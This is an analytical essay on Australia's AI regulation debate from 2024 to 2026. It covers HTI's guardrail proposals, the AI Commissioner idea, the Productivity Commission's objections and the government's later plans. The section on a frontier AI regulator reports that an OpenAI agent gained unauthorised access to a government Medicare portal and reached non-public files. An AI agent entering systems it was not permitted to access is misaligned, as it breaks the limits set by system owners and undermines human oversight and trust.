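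HTI's own reasoning counts against reducing liability for organisations that comply with the guardrails. It doubted the case for a new right to sue partly because breaching a guardrail need not cause harm, but it also said that compliance does not guarantee protection from harm. If the link between compliance and harm is too weak to justify a right to sue, it is also too weak to justify reducing liability. The law would already make allowances for the bank by requiring only reasonable steps.

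The conflict would mostly disappear if the reduction applied only to a regulator's penalties, not to compensation. HTI did not say whether it meant this, though it acknowledged that the incentives needed more detailed work. Its discussion also referred to "good-faith compliance", a condition it left out of the recommendation.

### A framework law or an AI Act

HTI considered either framework legislation or an Australian AI Act suitable, provided that Parliament drafted it carefully and built on existing laws and ways of enforcing them. HTI's own scheme fits an AI Act better. Under framework legislation, the presumption of liability, like the guardrails, might not take effect until Parliament amended other laws. Drafters could give the presumption and the piggy-back provision immediate effect, but the statute would then be close to an AI Act.

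If the government chose an AI Act, HTI preferred Canada's draft Artificial Intelligence and Data Act to the EU's law as a model, because it was simpler and probably easier to apply. The Canadian bill was simpler partly because, as first introduced, it left the definition of "high-impact" systems to later regulations. It lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended, so Australia cannot see how it would have worked in practice.

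### The AI Commissioner

Existing regulators would probably need help to enforce either kind of law. In 2021, Farthing, Howell and colleagues had proposed a body for this purpose, the AI Safety Commissioner. It would be independent of government, though it could sit within an existing organisation. It would mainly build regulators' technical knowledge, but would also monitor and investigate trends, advise policymakers and issue guidance. They did not want it to become a regulator, because AI has so many uses that they thought it better to regulate particular uses than the technology.

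HTI took up the idea in August 2023, when Farthing and her colleagues Davis and Santow answered the government's first consultation on AI. Their Recommendation 4 called for an "AI Commissioner" with five functions:

- giving independent advice and support to regulators, policymakers, government and business
- identifying important developments in AI and emerging risks
- considering the effects of AI on industry, individuals and society, especially people who were already marginalised
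- drawing together policy from federal, state and territory departments
- consulting regularly with experts, industry and civil society

All five functions were advisory. The commissioner would have had no power to order a company to change its system or to fine it.

HTI called the role "almost identical" to the one recommended in 2021, and disclosed that two of the submission's three authors had been responsible for the earlier recommendation. Farthing and Santow both co-wrote the 2021 report. The disclosure matters because HTI cited the strong support recorded in that report as evidence for its own proposal. UTS was also one of the report's major partners and one of the supporters it listed. This overlap doesn't make the proposal a bad one, but it means the two recommendations are not fully independent endorsements.

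The 2023 submission also called for an Australian AI Act, partly to establish the commissioner and protect its independence. HTI meant this Act to be framework legislation, which would define key terms and reform other laws without trying to contain every duty that applied to AI. Its willingness to accept framework legislation in 2024 was therefore less of a change than it might seem.

The ten recommendations in the 2024 submission do not include an AI Commissioner, which HTI had proposed earlier. HTI suggested that enforcement could go to a new regulator, an existing one such as the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, a group of regulators or an industry ombudsman, but did not choose among them. The closest it came to repeating its proposal was a brief mention of an "AI Safety Commission (or similar)" as one of several bodies that might provide training and advice to small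 firms.

HTI did not explain the omission. It may have considered a purely advisory body irrelevant now that the government was asking how to put the guardrails into law. But if several existing regulators were to enforce the guardrails, they would need the technical help that the commissioner was meant to provide.

The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), dated the same day as HTI's submission, supports an AI Act and an independent AI Commissioner. The commission argued that a regulator needed to do more than monitor and enforce, because businesses and government agencies were adopting AI quickly, often without understanding the risks, and needed education too. It asked for the body it had proposed in 2021 but expected the commissioner to have a role in enforcement, which the 2021 proposal had ruled out.

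Per Capita went further and wanted a commissioner to regulate AI across the whole economy under a new AI Act. Supporters of a commissioner therefore disagreed on whether it should mainly advise or enforce. Per Capita also asked the government to clarify how the duties and liability would apply to AI products already on the market, which HTI's recommendations do not address.

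## What the government did with the mandatory guardrails after 2024

In November 2024, a month after HTI made its submission, the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence's *Final report* (2024) made 13 recommendations to the government. The first was for a dedicated law similar to the department's third option, an AI Act covering the whole economy.

The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence gave its reasons in the second chapter of its report, *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*. It thought that amending laws one at a time would produce inconsistent rules and leave some rights unprotected while Parliament dealt with others. These are good reasons to reject the first option, but they are weak objections to framework legislation, which the committee also thought had merit. HTI had been willing to accept either.

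The committee wanted to define high-risk AI by principles supplemented with a list of examples, which is close to HTI's matrix. It also wanted the list to include general-purpose models, on which HTI had reached no view. The committee complained that the companies behind these models were secretive, had too much market power, had taken copyrighted work and had avoided its questions. Most of these complaints are about the companies' conduct rather than the danger of their models, and the guardrails would not address market power. The committee added that any firm able to build such a model could afford to comply, which is true of Google and Meta but less obviously true of a small company with a small language model.

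Two senators from the opposition Coalition, McGrath and Reynolds, dissented. In their *Dissenting report*, they wanted AI policy to protect security, intellectual property and democratic institutions without giving up the opportunities AI offers. The government did not respond to the committee until April 2026, and by then it had changed direction.

### The Productivity Commission and HTI disagree

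In an interim report published in August 2025, the Productivity Commission called for a pause on the mandatory guardrails until regulators had carried out "gap analyses". Each regulator would examine how people use AI in its field, whether AI makes serious harm more likely, and whether existing law can deal with the added risk.

HTI replied on 15 September. In *Submission to the Productivity Commission*, Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025) objected that the Commission had estimated that Australia would gain $116 billion from AI over ten years without estimating the cost of AI-related harm.

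HTI's figures are uneven evidence for the guardrails. Australians lost more than $2 billion to scams in 2024, and HTI cited a report that AI had driven losses up by more than 25% in early 2025. From this it suggested that AI might be adding about $500 million a year, which assumes that AI caused the whole increase and that the increase would last. Scammers are also unlikely to comply with a legal requirement to test their systems and keep records, so the guardrails would prevent little of this loss. HTI's other main example was Robodebt, which the government had expected to save $1.7 billion but which led to $2.4 billion in payouts. HTI acknowledged that Robodebt was not an AI system.

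Auditors found that the Australian Taxation Office was using 43 AI models and had not completed a data ethics assessment for 74% of them. The finding shows a large public agency neglecting the kind of check that the guardrails would have made compulsory, though it doesn't prove that the models harmed anyone.

The Commission did not change its mind. Its final report, the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), recommended AI-specific regulation only as "a last resort", where neither existing law nor new technology-neutral law could do the job. The Commission thought the guardrails worked well as voluntary guidance but had three objections to making them compulsory:

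- The department had not first worked out how much risk existing law, or new technology-neutral law, could deal with.
- The proposal could treat common tools such as ChatGPT and Claude as high-risk, because it covered general-purpose models above an unspecified technical threshold.
- The guardrails regulated processes instead of outcomes, and would duplicate rules that already applied in fields such as medical devices.

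The two points in the third objection are hard to reconcile. If medical device law already requires similar processes, and the Commission is content with that law, then regulating processes can't be wrong in itself. The remaining complaint is duplication, which HTI's proposed framework legislation addressed by making its definitions and duties defaults from which other laws could depart. Medical devices could therefore keep their own rules.

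HTI had become more definite since 2024 and now specifically recommended framework legislation, as part of a "third way" between leaving AI to existing law and passing detailed rules like the EU's. In describing this law, HTI kept the reasonable-steps standard and the presumption of liability but did not list the piggy-back provision.

### Which should come first

Both sides preferred technology-neutral law and accepted that some AI-specific law might be necessary. They disagreed mostly about timing. HTI thought reviewing all Australian law would be a "Herculean task" and proposed a quick review of the highest-risk areas while work on the guardrails continued. It also wanted the government to carry out reforms it had already accepted, such as changes to privacy law, instead of leaving them "sitting on the shelf" (Human Technology Institute, *HTI submission to the Productivity Commission Interim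 Report*, 2025).

The Commission answered that if officials designed the guardrails while the reviews were still under way, they would do so without knowing the findings. The importance of this depends on what the reviews were likely to find, and those finished by then had found fairly small gaps. The medicines regulator considered its legislation "largely appropriate" for AI, and the Treasury suggested clarifying who counts as the manufacturer of an AI product under consumer law.

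These results support the Commission's view that existing law works better than its critics suppose. But each review covered only one regime, and in 2024 the department was mainly worried about gaps across all of them, such as the difficulty of proving a case involving a system nobody can inspect. A regulator examining its own statute may miss such a gap, or may not think fixing it is its job. The Commission listed uncertain liability among the possible gaps but left it for further reviews, with no deadline beyond "as soon as possible".

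Each side also claimed that its approach would give businesses more certainty. The Commission argued that a new law would be uncertain until the courts had interpreted it. HTI argued that businesses were already putting off investment because they didn't know what rules were coming. It relied on unpublished research that it had carried out with the e61 Institute, so the evidence was not independent.

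That research also supports HTI's case less than HTI supposed. It compared three approaches and rated a pragmatic, technology-neutral one best for productivity. Under this approach, regulators rely on current law first and depart from it only where there is a case for doing so, which is nearly what the Commission recommended. The research does not show that Parliament should pass a framework law without waiting, as HTI needed it to.

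HTI's warning about delay was better founded. It argued that if the government waited, an emergency might determine the reforms, and that laws passed hastily after a crisis tend to be poor. It cited Australia's earlier experience with cybersecurity and social media.

### The National AI Plan

The government settled the argument for a time with its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025, a week before the date on the Commission's final report. The plan made existing law the foundation for dealing with AI and left regulators responsible for harm in their own fields. Its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, does not mention the mandatory guardrails.

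The Commission welcomed this as a move away from the guardrails, which it called a "previous proposal". That is the natural reading, though the government never formally withdrew them. It had dropped them as its general response to AI but left itself room to legislate later, saying it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary.

The government justified its approach as flexible and as using the expertise regulators already had. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, gave another reason in a May 2026 speech, summarised in MLex's *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026). He said the government had not created a single AI regulator because AI would be part of "every single part of our economy". This is a reasonable argument against making one body responsible for every use of AI, but a weaker one against the guardrails, since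 the department's framework option would have left enforcement to existing regulators.

The government offered the AI Safety Institute in place of the guardrails. Tim Ayres, who had succeeded Husic as industry minister, and Charlton had announced it in November 2025 in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*. The institute tests advanced models, monitors emerging risks and advises ministers and regulators. It received $29.8 million over four years.

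The safety institute's work overlaps with the role HTI proposed in 2023 for an AI Commissioner, who would also have advised regulators and watched for new risks. The government does not credit HTI with the idea in its account, and other countries already had safety institutes. HTI also wanted a law to protect the commissioner's independence, but the plan's safety chapter proposes none for the safety institute.

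HTI responded in an article, *Australia's National AI Plan: time to act*, that the plan "commits the Government to action" and that its success would depend on how quickly the government delivered.

The government responded to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026. It grouped the call for an AI Act with eleven other recommendations on safety and regulation, and neither accepted nor rejected it (Australian Government, 2026). It agreed that "a comprehensive regulatory approach is essential", but was referring to existing laws, including those on privacy, consumer protection, discrimination and work safety. It also said that the AI Safety Institute "will not be a regulator".

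### Standards for data centres

Mandatory rules returned to the agenda in July 2026, but for a different purpose. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced Australian Standards for AI, which the government expected to put into law early in 2027. Albanese also set up an Office of AI in his department. Its job is to coordinate the design of the standards and bring together AI work across the government, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

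The standards in this announcement mainly covered large data centres. Operators would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, cut their power demand when the grid needed it and use water efficiently. The government also promised that no company should train AI on Australian creative work without the artist's control. Computer Weekly reported that Albanese presented the framework as a way to attract foreign investment.

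Such a law would not help a jobseeker whom a CV scanner had wrongly rejected. The government planned to deal with harm to the public separately, through a list of AI consumer safety priorities. Henry Fraser, a legal scholar at the Queensland University of Technology, found that list hard to reconcile with the Treasury's conclusion, less than a year earlier, that consumer law was basically adequate. He also could not see how the priorities fitted together, who would be in charge of them, or what powers the Office of AI would have. The department had made a similar complaint in 2024 about regulating AI piece by piece.

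### A regulator for frontier AI

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files. On 10 November the government announced that it would create an AI safety regulator in response (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026).

The regulator would enforce legislated standards on every frontier AI company that wanted to operate in Australia (The New Indian Express, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026). Frontier companies, which develop the most advanced models, would have to report hacks (Stanciuc, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, 2026) and submit their models to independent evaluation. The government promised "significant penalties", in the words of Information Age's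 *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), but had not specified their size.

A rapid review of the incident went further, making 18 recommendations, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026). One was that companies should report misaligned behaviour by their AI, meaning conduct at odds with what people intended. Another was to consider changing the criminal law to cover companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct. Computer crimes usually depend on what a person intended, so the law is hard to apply when an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter.

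None of these measures is law yet. Mills (2026) expects legislation in early 2027, although the article's headline, *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, suggests the obligations are already in force. The data centre rules are not law yet either. Of the bodies the government has announced since 2025, the Office of AI and the AI Safety Institute exist, but the regulator does not.

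The November announcement is compatible with what Charlton had said in May, though it looks like a reversal. He had argued against one regulator for all uses of AI, and the new body would supervise only a small number of developers. Elsewhere, he had treated frontier risks as a separate category, which included misalignment "above all". Existing regulators know a good deal about misleading advertising and unsafe medical devices, but much less about an agent that chooses its own way to reach a goal.

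HTI's warning about emergencies also seems more justified after November. The government had promised to intervene if necessary, and it announced a safety regulator only after an AI system had entered one of its own databases. However, it has not rushed to legislate. It had been planning standards of some kind since July, and its timetable leaves a few months for drafting.

### How the plan compares with HTI's advice

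| | HTI's advice in 2024 | The government's plan in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who would have duties | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| Regulator | New or existing, one or several | A new AI safety regulator |
| Incident reporting | Not one of its two proposed additional guardrails | Required |
| Outside evaluation | Auditors for most high-risk systems, a regulator for the most dangerous | Independent evaluation of models |
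| Punishment | Civil penalties, with criminal liability only for very serious defiance | Penalties not yet specified, with criminal-law changes under discussion |
| Redress for people harmed | Presumption of liability and a piggy-back provision | Not among the main measures reported |

The first row shows the biggest difference. HTI's scheme began with the setting in which an organisation used AI, so it could cover a bank, a hospital or a supermarket, whereas the 2026 plan begins with the companies that build the most powerful models. HTI had no settled view on how the law should treat general-purpose models, so its submission offers little guidance on the part of AI the government has chosen to regulate.

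Both HTI's scheme and the plan include outside evaluation, but the evaluators would look for different things. A frontier model tester might check whether the model can break into computer systems or ignores instructions. An auditor under HTI's scheme would check whether a particular credit tool was accurate for the customers a bank used it on. A model could pass the first kind of test and still assess small businesses' credit inaccurately. The overlap is not evidence that HTI influenced the plan, since conformity assessment was already on the department's list of guardrails.

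The government's plan is stronger than HTI's advice on incident reporting. HTI's advice mostly covered what organisations should do before and during the use of AI, and what a court should do afterwards. With a duty to report incidents, a regulator would learn of problems that no victim had discovered, which were a weak point in HTI's bank example. As announced, though, the duty would apply to frontier companies and not to the bank in that example.

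The plan is also harsher than HTI wanted and may be less useful to people who suffer harm. Penalties could deter a large developer but would not compensate anyone, whereas HTI's presumption of liability would have helped some people sue.

### The new privacy duty

In 2024, as part of a first round of privacy reform, Parliament passed a new obligation that will apply to many ordinary users of AI. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in substantially automated decisions that affect people's rights or interests. According to the Australian Government, a policy must state the kinds of decisions and the kinds of personal information used in them.

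The duty is technology-neutral, so it would cover a simple scheme like Robodebt as well as a machine-learning model. But it requires much less than the individual explanations and human review that HTI had asked for. Under the new duty, a rejected jobseeker might learn from an employer's privacy policy that software screens applications, but not why it rejected theirs. The Senate committee had recommended a right to ask for meaningful information about how such decisions are made. The government was still considering that recommendation in April 2026.
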